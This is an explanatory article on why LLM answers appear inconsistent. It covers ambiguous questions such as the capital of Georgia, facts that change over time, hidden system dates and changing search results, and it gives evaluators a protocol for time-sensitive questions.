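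The objection about length has less force against the Consistent Reasoning Paradox, because its proof limits how long the failing sentence needs to be. For a system written in MATLAB, the proof gives a failing sentence at most 3,300 characters longer than the system's own code. But a large language model has billions of parameters, and a question that contained them all would be far longer than the model could accept. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the sentence needs only the code that handles basic arithmetic. A neural network has no separate arithmetic program to copy, so it is unclear what that code would be.

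A second objection is that a system can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail rarely. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that the probability of error can be brought as close to zero as desired, given enough good training data and a suitable algorithm. Suppose users ask question number k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and a system fails on every question after the twentieth. It fails on infinitely many questions, but a user meets a failure less than once in a million. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that practical failures come from the data or the algorithm, not from the limits that theorems of this type establish. Their guarantee is also idealised, since it requires good data and some knowledge of how long the inputs will be. Bowen Xu expects errors to persist for a different reason, which is that future questions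 need not resemble past ones. He also warns against abstaining on everything unfamiliar, since a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to double 1.

Ravikumar uses the paradox to argue that benchmarks should reward models for abstaining when they are likely to be wrong. His classification of abstentions gives the "I don't know" of this theorem its own category. He groups the paradox with two experimental studies, one of models that call tools they do not have and one of models that rewrite text to remove sensitive inferences, and argues that all three point to the same missing ability. He says he would abandon this reading if a method without abstention fixed all three problems at once.

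He does not apply the theorem directly to current models, because they do not reason consistently in the required sense. He also does not claim that a practical rule, such as declining below a set confidence, computes the "I don't know" function. He conjectures that training for honesty helps where a model can detect its own uncertainty, but not where it is confident but wrong. The theorem can't establish this claim about real models, so the case for rewarding abstention has to rest on the experiments and on the harm that wrong answers do.

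The same caution applies to consistency scores. The theorem shows that an abstention need not be a fault, but it does not justify declining one wording of the *Homeland* question. A model could answer every wording correctly from a short list that pairs each one with Showtime, because the question involves no comparison of numbers hidden inside programs. The theorem also does not determine how often a system should abstain. A system that says "I don't know" to everything and one with a budget large enough to answer almost every question are both trustworthy and both reason consistently.

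## How do ambiguous and underspecified questions produce apparent contradictions?

Everyday questions often have more than one meaning. A model that knows Georgia is both a country and an American state can answer "What is the capital of Georgia?" with Tbilisi in one conversation and Atlanta in the next. The answers seem contradictory, but the model has the same knowledge both times and is interpreting the question differently.

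Several things can change whether a model reads "What is the capital of Georgia?" as a question about the country or the American state. Random sampling may start the reply with "Tbilisi" one time and "Atlanta" another. Rewording the question can favor the country if the new phrases are more common in texts about countries than in texts about American states. An earlier remark, such as a mention of Florida, can favor the state. In all these cases the model has a stable answer for each reading, and only the choice of reading varies.

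### How often the answers clash

Suppose a model never makes a mistake once it has adopted a reading, and it takes Georgia to be the country 70% of the time. Two independent replies then clash in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), as they did for the model that named Showtime 70% of the time and HBO 30%, but this model never says anything false. With more than two readings, the clash rate is 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of reading i. For four equally likely readings, it is 75%. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) includes this quantity among its measures of how ambiguous a question is. It also proves that the spread of a model's answers equals the spread of its readings if each reading leads to a single answer and no two readings lead to the same one.

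Two wordings may favour different readings. If the model adopts the country reading with probability p under one wording and q under the other, the clash rate is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the rate is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. The table compares this rate with how often answers to each wording clash when the evaluator repeats that wording. The last column assumes that a model at temperature zero always adopts the more likely reading.

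| Chance of the country reading under each wording | Clash between wordings | Average clash on repeats | Clash at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 42% | 42% | Never |
| 90% and 60% | 42% | 33% | Never |
| 90% and 30% | 66% | 30% | Always |
| 98% and 98% | 4% | 4% | Never |

Repeated sampling, the usual check for chance variation, does not remove the problem. In the third row, an evaluator who subtracts the 30% as noise is left with 36 percentage points and may conclude that the model's beliefs change with the wording. The remainder is always (p − q)², here 0.6². Turning off the randomness doesn't help either, because it makes the apparent contradiction in the third row certain and completely hides the ambiguity in the other rows.

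Genuine contradictions can be mixed in with the apparent ones. Suppose the model from the first row also makes some factual errors, so that under either reading it gives its usual answer 90% of the time and a different, wrong one 10% of the time. Two replies follow the same reading in 58% of pairs, and 18% of those pairs clash, which adds about 10 percentage points to the clash rate. If answers to different readings never coincide, the total is 52%. Only a fifth of the clashes are real contradictions, and an evaluator who counts them all will think the model is far less stable than it is.

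A model's answers alone can't show which contradictions are real. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that no calculation on the distribution of a model's answers can distinguish ignorance from a question that has several valid answers. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Georgia says Tbilisi 70% of the time and Atlanta 30%. If both answers are valid in exactly those proportions, the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the truth is 0. If Atlanta is the only valid answer, the divergence is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. In general, the least likely of K answers has a probability of at most 1/K, so if it is the only valid answer, the divergence is at least ln K. The paper focuses on clear questions with several right answers, such as which drug to take for type 2 diabetes, but the proof uses only the distribution and so applies to ambiguous questions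 too.

An earlier result seems to conflict with this. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) found that agreement between repeated replies still predicted correctness on questions with several right answers. But its questions asked for all the answers, such as every judge in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*, so two good replies should give the same list. Good replies may differ when a question asks for only one of several right answers.

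### False agreement

The last row of the table shows the opposite error. A model that interprets Georgia as the country 98% of the time gives conflicting answers in only 4% of pairs, so it looks consistent and certain. But the question is still ambiguous, and anyone who meant the state almost always gets the wrong capital.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions for *Why Don't You Know?*. The first version had one right answer, the second accepted any one of several, and the third left out a detail needed to answer it. In one example from their instructions, a question about the first club to win three European football trophies was made underspecified by replacing the trophies' names with "all three of those tournaments". They gave the questions to five models and applied 16 methods of estimating uncertainty.

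The models almost always picked a reading and answered. GPT-4.1 was right on 95% of the single-answer questions, but it did not ask for clarification on any of the 539 questions with a missing detail. The highest clarification rate was 3.5%, for a small Llama model. Uncertainty estimates were lower on the questions with a missing detail than on clear questions that the model got wrong, so the methods tended to give an arbitrary choice of reading a higher reliability score than an ordinary mistake.

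Goloburda and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked replies from most to least reliable, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Agreement between repeated answers was among the methods that did worse when the researchers added questions with missing details to the single-answer questions. Its score fell from 0.51 to 0.36. Questions with several right answers caused the reverse problem, because correct answers look unreliable when a model names a different example each time.

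Clarifying questions were almost entirely absent, partly because the prompt required one short sentence with "only the answer" and no extra text. A model that followed this instruction could hardly ask which tournaments the user meant. The result is still relevant to consistency tests, which often require short answers because they are easier to score.

Models may also detect a second reading and not mention it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of search questions in which annotators recorded the different readings. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked for an answer, the models gave an answer more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The recognition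 figures overstate the models' ability to detect ambiguity, because many models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognised only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions.

In other cases the model can produce only one answer. Even the strongest model that Tang and colleagues tested gave, on average, well under the full number of valid answers. Perfect agreement can therefore mean that a model can identify only one reading of the question, or that it can identify several but always picks the same one. It could have warned the user about the ambiguity only in the second case.

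Ambiguity may have little effect on how often a model repeats its answer. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) used sentences such as "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him", in which "him" could be either man, and similar sentences whose meaning was clearer. GPT-4o chose from five options, ranging from definitely one person to definitely the other. Over three runs, it made the same choice every time for 43.5% of the clearer sentences and 40.4% of the ambiguous ones. Among human annotators, agreement fell from 21.6% to 9.4%. The human figures measure agreement between different people, and one person who judged the same sentence three times might also stick to one reading. But the drop shows that readers found the sentences ambiguous, which could not be inferred from GPT-4o's agreement with itself.

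False agreement can also arise when a model's reading of a question changes but its answer doesn't. A model with information about only the 2016 film of *The Jungle Book* may answer "Scarlett Johansson" even when it interprets the question as being about the 1967 film. Nahum and colleagues call this suppression, because missing knowledge leads the model to give the same answer under different readings. They distinguish it from cases in which the readings share an answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. That agreement is harmless until the model is also asked for the building's height, which differs between the two measures.

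An ambiguous question can also hide a real contradiction. Suppose a model consistently names Sterling Holloway as the voice of Kaa in the 1967 film of The Jungle Book, but names a different actor each time it is asked about the 2016 film. If it interprets every question that doesn't specify a film as being about the earlier one, it will answer "Sterling Holloway" to every wording and get a perfect consistency score, because no question in the test specifies the 2016 film.

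### How common the defect is

Estimates of the share of benchmark questions that are ambiguous or underspecified range from about a sixth to more than half, depending on the benchmark and on what counts as a defect.

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks and all 824 from a fourth. Their classifier flagged 15.9% of the questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% of those from FRAMES, whose questions chain several facts together. One TriviaQA question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". These are different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. The recorded answer is Mendelssohn, but Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Wagner. A model that gave each answer once would seem to contradict itself about a single piece.

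The classifier is a small language model that was right on 71% of the questions in one check and 77% in another, which used questions reviewed by a linguistics expert. If it wrongly flagged 23% of clear questions, it would flag at least 23% of any benchmark. It flagged only 16% of TriviaQA, so its false-alarm rate there must be lower, although false alarms could still account for most of the 16%. If it misclassifies 23% of both clear and unclear questions on FRAMES, the true share of unclear questions there is about 56%. The FRAMES figure is therefore more informative than the TriviaQA figure. Huang and colleagues also found that accuracy mostly rose after they rewrote the flagged questions, which suggests that many of the defects were real.

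Human labels also show a high rate of ambiguity. In the AmbigQA sample that Su and Cardie used, 575 of the 1,000 questions were ambiguous, with an average of about 4.3 readings each. If all the readings were equally likely and a model chose among them at random, two of its answers to the same ambiguous question would appear to conflict about three times in four. But AmbigQA's annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer, so they recorded some readings that few people asking the question would have in mind. Huang and colleagues left the dataset out of their classifier's main test set for this reason, and because its annotators had disagreed about how vague a question must be to count as ambiguous.

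Ambiguity may be at least as common in questions about pictures. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, audited two benchmarks in which a model needs an encyclopedia to answer questions about a photograph, such as one of a plant. They judged 59% of E-VQA questions and 47% of InfoSeek questions to be ambiguous.

| Missing detail | Example | E-VQA | InfoSeek |
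|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | "How big can this plant become?" (height or diameter) | 21.5% | 17.3% |
| Place, or how precisely to name it | "In which country or region does this animal live?" | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| Time | "When is the mating period?" (season, month or age) | 10% | 2% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to producing questions in bulk, through templates and automatic conversion from a database, which drops the qualifiers that would have made the meaning clear.

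Not all of these defects produce apparent contradictions. "North America" and "the United States" are both reasonable answers to the question about where an animal lives, and a scorer that accepts a city and its country as compatible should accept these too. The largest category in the table may therefore do little harm to a consistency score if the scorer compares meanings. But "two metres" and "half a metre" for the size of a plant would look like a contradiction under almost any scoring rule.

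If clear questions never produced contradictions and ambiguous ones did in 42% of pairs, a benchmark with 16% ambiguous questions would show contradictions in about 7% of pairs, and one with 53% would show them in about 22%. A model that always interpreted each question the same way would show none on either benchmark.

### Do models choose a reading afresh each time?

The figure of 42% assumes that each reply chooses its reading independently. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to this assumption with number sequences. The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is 4x + 3, but with 15 under a less obvious rule that combines the binary digits of 3x and 3. Sequences are useful here because researchers can list the possible rules in advance and work out which sequences fit more than one.

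Bartsch and colleagues asked the model for the next number in a sequence in one conversation, and for the rule, written as a short piece of code, in another. The prompts listed the possible rules and included eight worked examples. The researchers counted the two replies as consistent if the rule produced the original sequence followed by the model's number. They ran the model at temperature zero and compared its consistency with that expected from an equally able model that picked at random among the valid answers.

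| Model | Observed consistency | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% |

The models mostly settled on the same reading in both conversations, and telling them to choose at random between the possible rules made little difference. When a sequence had only one valid rule, GPT-4 stated it correctly just 59% of the time, so many of its failures on ambiguous sequences were probably ordinary mistakes rather than changes of reading.

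However, in the five most probable outputs that Bartsch and colleagues could see, text-davinci-003 almost always gave the correct continuations based on other readings a higher probability than any wrong number. A different sampling setting could therefore have produced those answers. When the task was to choose a rule, the other correct rules ranked above all the wrong ones at most 30% of the time.

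The models also judged their own consistency poorly. When shown their own rule and number, the two weaker models tended to call them consistent when they were not, while GPT-4 underestimated its consistency. Asking a model whether its answers agree therefore cannot replace comparing the answers directly.

These models are long out of date, but more recent results from Goloburda and colleagues and from Shore and colleagues also suggest that models tend to keep to one reading. A calculation that treats every reply as an independent choice of reading will therefore usually overestimate how often replies to the same wording contradict each other. An overestimate is less certain across different wordings, because each wording can consistently favour a different reading.

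### When the question settles the reading

A model is at fault for changing its reading of a question if the wording or context already makes the meaning clear. The best direct evidence comes from *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024), which tested six models in four studies, using 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as Apple, Amazon, Jaguar and Disney.

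1. They checked that each model could say something sensible about both meanings, for example the fruit and the company called Apple.
2. They asked the model to group a list of names by what they had in common, to see which meaning it preferred. All six models treated the animal and fruit names as animals and fruits, but treated the surnames and place names as companies.
3. They asked for a property that fits only one of the two meanings, such as a founding year for the company or a colour for the fruit.
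4. They took facts from the model's replies and asked the same model whether those facts were correct.

In the third study, the researchers ignored whether the fact was right and scored only whether the model had adopted the right meaning. It did so 85.3% of the time on average, from 77.6% for Gemma, one of the smallest models, to 91.9% for GPT-4o. Preference made a clear difference, even when the prompt named the type of thing:

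| Prompt | Preferred meaning | Other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Property only ("the founding year for Apple") | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| Property and type ("the founding year for company Apple") | 99.0% | 85.1% |

When Sedova and colleagues asked Mixtral for the gender of Amazon, meaning the mythical warrior, it replied that Amazon.com is a company and has no gender. It also refused to give a date of birth for "a person Boeing" because Boeing is a corporation. Sedova and colleagues link such errors to fame, since each company's Wikipedia page gets far more views than the page for the warriors or for Boeing's founder. They allow that a few of the errors may be excusable because some of the properties may themselves be ambiguous. Most are not excusable, because the model's answers in the first study had shown knowledge of the meaning it later missed.

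The fourth study found real contradictions, and no model confirmed everything it had said. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave that date as his date of birth. The question named both the person and the date, so a change in interpretation can't explain the denial. An evaluator who attributed every contradiction to an ambiguous name would have missed this one.

### When nothing settles the reading

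Switching between readings of an ambiguous question can be a shortcoming even if the question gives no clue to which one is meant. Suppose that 70% of the people who ask about the capital of Georgia mean the country. A model that always answers Tbilisi gives 70% of them the answer they wanted. A model that answers Tbilisi 70% of the time and Atlanta 30% of the time does so for only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Nahum and colleagues give the example of a question about the face on the ten-dollar bill, which is more likely to mean the American bill than the Canadian or Australian one. Keeping to the most likely reading is sensible there, and switching at random serves users worse even if every answer is true on some reading.

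The more consistent model can therefore be better for a reason unrelated to its beliefs about capitals or banknotes. It still gives 30% of its users the capital of a place they didn't ask about, which it could avoid by naming both cities or asking which Georgia they mean.

Users can reasonably expect more consistency within a single conversation. If a model says the capital of Georgia is Tbilisi and later, without new information, says it is Atlanta, the user will probably take the second answer as a correction of the first. The model should keep to its reading or say that it is changing it. If the user then explains what the question meant, the model has to change its reading completely, and *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models often fail to do so.

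Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash writing, planning and coding tasks in which the first request was unclear and a later message clarified it. In one illustration, a user wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting, is told that the review is an engineering inquiry into a failed launch, and adds the technical causes but keeps the upbeat executive tone. They compared this order with two others that contained the same information.

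| Order of information | Gemini 2.5 Pro: success | Gemini 2.5 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Explanation first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Unclear request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Traces of the abandoned reading were about twice as common in code as in prose, perhaps because an early assumption shapes a program's structure and is harder to edit out. Lin and colleagues treat the effect of order as only preliminary evidence, since models may also give more weight to recent messages. Another limitation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the replies, including its own. But an explicit instruction to discard the old reading reduced the traces, which supports the view that the models had kept that reading even with the explanation in their input.

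If the user clarifies a question partway through a test conversation, a model may be right to change its answer and wrong to repeat it. Agreement between the two answers, which an evaluator would usually count in the model's favor, can therefore be a sign of error.

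## How do dates and changing facts produce apparent contradictions?

A fact that changes, such as the number of countries in NATO or the name of the American president, can also make two correct answers look contradictory. Barack Obama was president until 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump took office, and a model may answer "Who is the president of the United States?" with Obama in one conversation and Trump in another.

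At least four causes can produce such a clash, and they look identical in the score.

| Cause | Is it a failure of belief? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The question leaves its date open | No, if each answer is right for the date the model assumed | Ask again with a stated date |
| The model has stored both an old and a new answer | Not about either fact, but the model may not pick the current one | Ask about one date before the change and one after it |
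| The model is unsure what today's date is | Yes, but about the date and not the office | Ask for today's date, then state it and repeat the question |
| The replies come from different days, model versions or search results | The test can't tell | Repeat both wordings on one day with the same version and documents |

### One office, four questions

Suppose the model answers Obama once and Trump once to each of the following questions.

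| Question | What the two answers show |
|---|---|
| Who is the president of the United States? | Nothing yet, since each reply may refer to a different date |
| Who is currently the president? | The replies may assume different dates for today |
| Who was president in 2017? | Both are right, Obama until 20 January and Trump afterwards |
| Who was president on 1 June 2016? | A real contradiction, because only Obama held the office |

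The word "currently" shows that a question is about the present, but it doesn't give the model the date. Even a year may be too vague. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, call a period "transitional" if a fact holds for only part of it. Their example is 1865, when Andrew Johnson became president in April.

An evaluator can avoid these problems by attaching a date to each answer. If only one person can hold an office at a time, two answers contradict each other only when they name different people for the same day. For example, naming Obama as US president on 1 June 2016 is compatible with naming Trump on 1 June 2018, but not with naming Trump on 1 June 2016. If a reply gives no date, the evaluator can ask which date the model meant, but the model may invent one that makes its answer correct. It is safer to ask again in a new conversation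 with the date in the question.

The date of the model's answer matters too. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that records when each fact was true in the world and when the system learned or withdrew it. If a new fact replaces an old one, the system marks the old one as expired but keeps it. An evaluator can keep records in the same way.

A question can also specify a date by naming an event. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on time-dependent questions, gives the example of who was the British prime minister when the Berlin Wall fell. This question has one answer, but a model can get it wrong by misdating the event, so stating the date directly makes a cleaner test.

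### Questions that leave the date open

Questions in existing datasets often omit the date that their answers depend on. For SituatedQA, a dataset of questions that depend on time or place, Zhang and Choi had annotators judge about 9,000 questions from four existing datasets. In every dataset, the answers to at least 10% of the questions changed over time, and in some the share was as high as 30%. The people who built those datasets had recorded the answer that was current at the time.

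For about 2,400 of the time-dependent questions, annotators wrote a short timeline with the current answer, the previous one and the dates of the changes. The researchers could then add a phrase such as "as of 2017" to a question to give it a single answer. Timelines also help distinguish contradictions caused by a missing date from factual errors. Reggie Miller held the NBA record for three-point shots in 2005, and Ray Allen held it in 2014. If a model names Miller once and Allen once, the missing date is a likely cause, but Michael Jordan would be a wrong answer for any date.

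Timelines take a lot of work to build, so Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions*, tried to identify questions that leave the date open automatically. They labelled 3,879 of the 8,162 questions in their dataset, TempAmbiQA, as ambiguous in time. Their method adds different years to a question ("as of 2001", "as of 2003") and flags it if a language model's answer changes. The best version found 86% of the ambiguous questions, but 41% of the questions it flagged were not ambiguous. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed questions and false flags, was 0.70, a small improvement on the 0.64 that flagging every question would have scored.

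The method will also flag a question about a fixed fact as time-dependent if the model has no stable answer to it, because the model will give different answers for different years. In a consistency test, an evaluator who discards every flagged question may therefore discard real contradictions along with the apparent ones.

### Old and new answers in one model

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for cases in which a model has learned who now holds an office but still favours the previous holder. They took 8,746 hand-overs between 2010 and 2024 from the database Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested four open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, none of which had been further trained as a chatbot. For each hand-over, they compared the probabilities of the old and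 new names after two prompts, one about who "is" the office-holder and one about who held the office "as of" a date in the new holder's term.

When the prompt gave no date, every model favoured the old name in 53% or 54% of hand-overs. Stored conflicts explain only a small part of this. Hossain and colleagues counted a conflict only if the dated prompt made the new name both reasonably probable and more probable than the old one. Of the roughly 4,700 cases in which each model favoured the old name, between 101 and 596 met this test. In most of the others, the model had perhaps never properly learned the new name.

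The researchers then tried other prompts on the conflict cases and found that giving a date worked better than asking for the current fact. Putting "In" and the date before the original question made the models favour the new name in 61% to 81% of cases, compared with 15% to 42% when the prompt asked for the current, most up-to-date fact.

The 61% to 81% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had selected cases in which a similar dated prompt already favoured the new name. In the remaining 19% to 39%, the model favoured different people under the two dated prompts. An unspecified date can't easily explain this, so these cases are more interesting for a consistency test. However, these results only show which of two supplied names the model preferred. When the models wrote freely, they often produced definitions or other text that named nobody, and no prompt reliably produced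 the new name.

Models also appear to treat changing facts differently from fixed ones. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) compared facts with one fixed answer, such as a country's capital; facts with several fixed answers, such as its neighbours; and facts that change, such as a footballer's club. The facts with several fixed answers are a useful control, because a player with several past clubs may look much like a country with several neighbours in the training text. Llama-2's average confidence was 0.55 on single fixed answers, 0.41 on several fixed answers and 0.28 on changing ones. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations could tell changing facts from those with several fixed answers 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 60% for one using only the wording of the sentence patterns. If low confidence makes answers vary more, the same model will get a lower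 consistency score on a test with many changing facts than on one about fixed facts.

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DynamicQA*, also found more internal conflict on changing facts. But they concluded that such facts are harder to update by giving the model new text, whereas Fierro and colleagues found them easier to update in most models. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, applied each study's method to the other's data. The MuLan result held under both methods, but the DynamicQA data gave mixed results. DynamicQA used the number of Wikipedia edits to decide which facts change, so it labelled some stable facts, such as who directed a film, as changing. Two different answers about a film's director are more likely to refer to two films with the same title than to two dates. An evaluator who selects time-sensitive questions by edit counts would also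 include some stable facts.

### When the clash survives a stated date

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested whether models can place facts in time. Their dataset, TimeStress, has 2,003 well-known past facts, such as Obama's presidency, with an average of 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates per fact. The dates are years, months or exact days. For example, a model passes one comparison if it gives "Barack Obama" a higher probability after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than after the same question about 1998. It is robust on a fact if it passes every comparison for that fact.

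The five most robust of the 18 models passed 72% to 83% of comparisons on average, but the best was robust on only 6% of the facts, meaning that it passed every comparison for them. That criterion is very strict. If every correct date is compared with every incorrect one of the same type, a typical fact involves about 270 comparisons. A model with an independent 99% chance of passing each one would pass them all for only about 7% of facts. A model that fails a comparison could also still answer correctly. For example, "Barack Obama" could still be its most probable answer for 2011.

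Even on facts where a model passed at least 95% of comparisons, 28% of the incorrect dates that beat a correct one were further from the period's midpoint than the period's whole length, so these errors were not just near misses around a hand-over. Knowledge also did not always carry over from one type of date to another. In 38% of cases where one of the five most robust models passed every comparison for one type, such as years, it failed at least one for another type, such as exact days. Someone who knows that Obama was president throughout 2011 also knows who was president on 15 November 2011. *Temporal Referential Consistency* (Bajpai and Chakraborty, 2025) likewise found that models are not consistent enough across different ways of referring to time.

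The models tested in TimeStress are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the study shows why an evaluator can't assume that all contradictory answers about a changing fact are harmless. If two questions state the same date and the fact did not change on that day, contradictory answers are a real inconsistency.

### Does the model know what day it is?

A model that answers as if it were still 2016 will name Obama as the current president. It is wrong about the date but may be right about every presidency. Asking it for today's date can produce a misleading answer, though this seems the obvious check.

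van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's current year in two ways. They asked for it directly, and they also gave the model openings such as "In 2022 there" to see at which year it stopped continuing with "was" and began to prefer "is" or "will". Then they stated a current year in the instructions and measured both again, for 351 target years between 1900 and 2250. A small model trained with such instructions reported the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. For Qwen3.5-27B, a larger and more recent model, the figures were 100% and 53%.

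Most of those target years are far from the present, so the test is harder than one that tells a model it is 2026 and not 2024. The study also does not show whether a model names office-holders based on the year it reports or the year its verb tenses imply. The evaluator should therefore put the date in the question and not rely on the date the model assumes.

### Replies from different days

Many models receive the current date in hidden instructions that software adds before the user's message. An evaluator who sends one wording on Monday and another on Tuesday may therefore also be changing the date in the prompt without knowing it.

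The hidden date given to a model can change its answers even to questions that have nothing to do with time. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only this date for six models on four benchmarks, including school mathematics and programming. Between two dates in 2024–2026, a median of 6.6% of items switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Most of the switches cancelled out in the overall accuracy, so evaluators could miss them, but a consistency test counts each one. When the researchers kept the date and everything else fixed, the models reproduced their replies exactly. None of the 11 widely used evaluation programs they examined fixes the date by default.

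In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, giving them dates from throughout 2024. Accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. These are the extremes of a whole year, so two ordinary days would usually differ less. No date was reliably better than the others. For a week, the researchers also tested GPT-5.1, which receives the date from OpenAI's servers. Its scores varied by up to 4 points between days, but repeating a test on the same day gave identical scores.

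If the hidden date changes a model's answer to an arithmetic problem, the two answers conflict, since the correct answer is the same every day. But the evaluator would be wrong to attribute the conflict to the problem's wording, because the date caused it.

Chatbots can change in other ways between days. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), ratings of presidential actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The study suggests that the service may have sent requests to different models, the developer may have updated the model, or web searches may have returned new information. Logging the version helps only if the service reports it. *Ask Again* (2026) recorded the model labels that came with repeated queries to three services. Perplexity gave no label, and the labels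 for ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes changed between repeats.

Search results change as well. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) repeated searches for the same 2,000 quiz questions after about three months and compared the top three results. Ignoring order, the average overlap (shared pages divided by distinct pages across both lists) was only 0.47 on one benchmark and 0.40 on another. The quality of the evidence apparently changed much less than the pages did, so different results need not lead to different answers. But if the answers do differ, the evaluator can't attribute the difference to the model without knowing which pages it read each time.

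The dates attached to documents can cause problems even when the text stays the same. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page. In one example, the older version lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one lists him with the Boston Bruins. The question asks about 16 July 2025, after the move. Each version also carried a collection date, which records when the page was fetched and has no bearing on where Harris played. The researchers dated one version 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped the dates.

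When the older version had the date that matched the question, accuracy fell by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open-weight models. Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped. The effects on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were small. A model that changes its answer after the swap has contradicted itself about a stated date, but the error comes from how it reads the documents and need not involve its stored knowledge.

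### Forecasts

A forecast also needs two dates, one for the event and one for the evidence. Suppose that in March a model with access to the news gives a candidate a 30% chance of winning an election, and in June, after a good poll, it gives 60%. The two forecasts are about the same election but use different evidence, so they don't conflict.

Coherence does limit how a forecast can respond to evidence. If the model thinks in March that the June poll has a 40% chance of being good, and that the candidate's chance of winning would be 60% after a good poll and 10% after a bad one, its March forecast has to be

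0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

A June forecast of either 60% or 10% is then consistent with the model's March forecasts. A model would be incoherent if it forecast 30% in March but its conditional forecasts were above 30% for every possible poll result. An evaluator could detect this in March by asking for the conditional forecasts in separate conversations.

The same forecasting question can also refer to different events on different dates. "Will there be an election within the next year?" covers a different period in June than in March, so two forecasts can properly differ even when they use the same evidence. A fixed deadline prevents this. If the deadline, evidence, stated date and model version are all the same, different probabilities for the same event are inconsistent, except for chance variation, which repeated sampling can measure.

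### A protocol for time-sensitive questions

1. Choose a reference date and put it in every wording, for example "as of 1 June 2016". For a test of stored knowledge, the date should be well before the end of the model's training data and not close to a known change.
2. Keep the hidden date the same throughout. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing it where possible, but for time-sensitive questions it is better to fix it, because a model without a date may have to guess. If the provider adds the date, send all the wordings of a question on the same day.
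3. Log the model version, the time of each reply and any documents the model retrieved. If the test isn't about searching, save one set of documents and supply it with every wording, without collection dates.
4. Compare only answers about the same date. For forecasts, the evidence must also be the same. Count other pairs as not comparable, since treating them as agreements would be as wrong as treating them as contradictions.

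Working out which of two contradictory answers is right also requires checking the date of the answer key. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, compared the answer keys of five popular benchmarks with the results of a web search in July 2025. Depending on the benchmark, between 24% and 64% of the answers to time-sensitive questions did not match. One benchmark still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. Some of the mismatches are probably search errors, since a human check found the search procedure right only about 90% of the time. The 64% is especially doubtful because it comes from a set of yes-or-no questions, where even random answers would disagree with the key only half the time.

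## How can evaluators find and repair ambiguous questions?

Adding a date fixes a question about a changing fact, but not one like "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. An evaluator has to notice the two readings and then decide what to do with the question. Ambiguity is hard to notice because its most obvious sign, a model answering differently each time, is also a sign of an unstable belief.

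### Annotators and classifiers

The most direct way to find ambiguous questions is to ask people. They need careful instructions, since annotators who look for every possible reading will record some that hardly anyone intends. Each question also needs at least two annotators, because one person may settle on a reading without noticing others.

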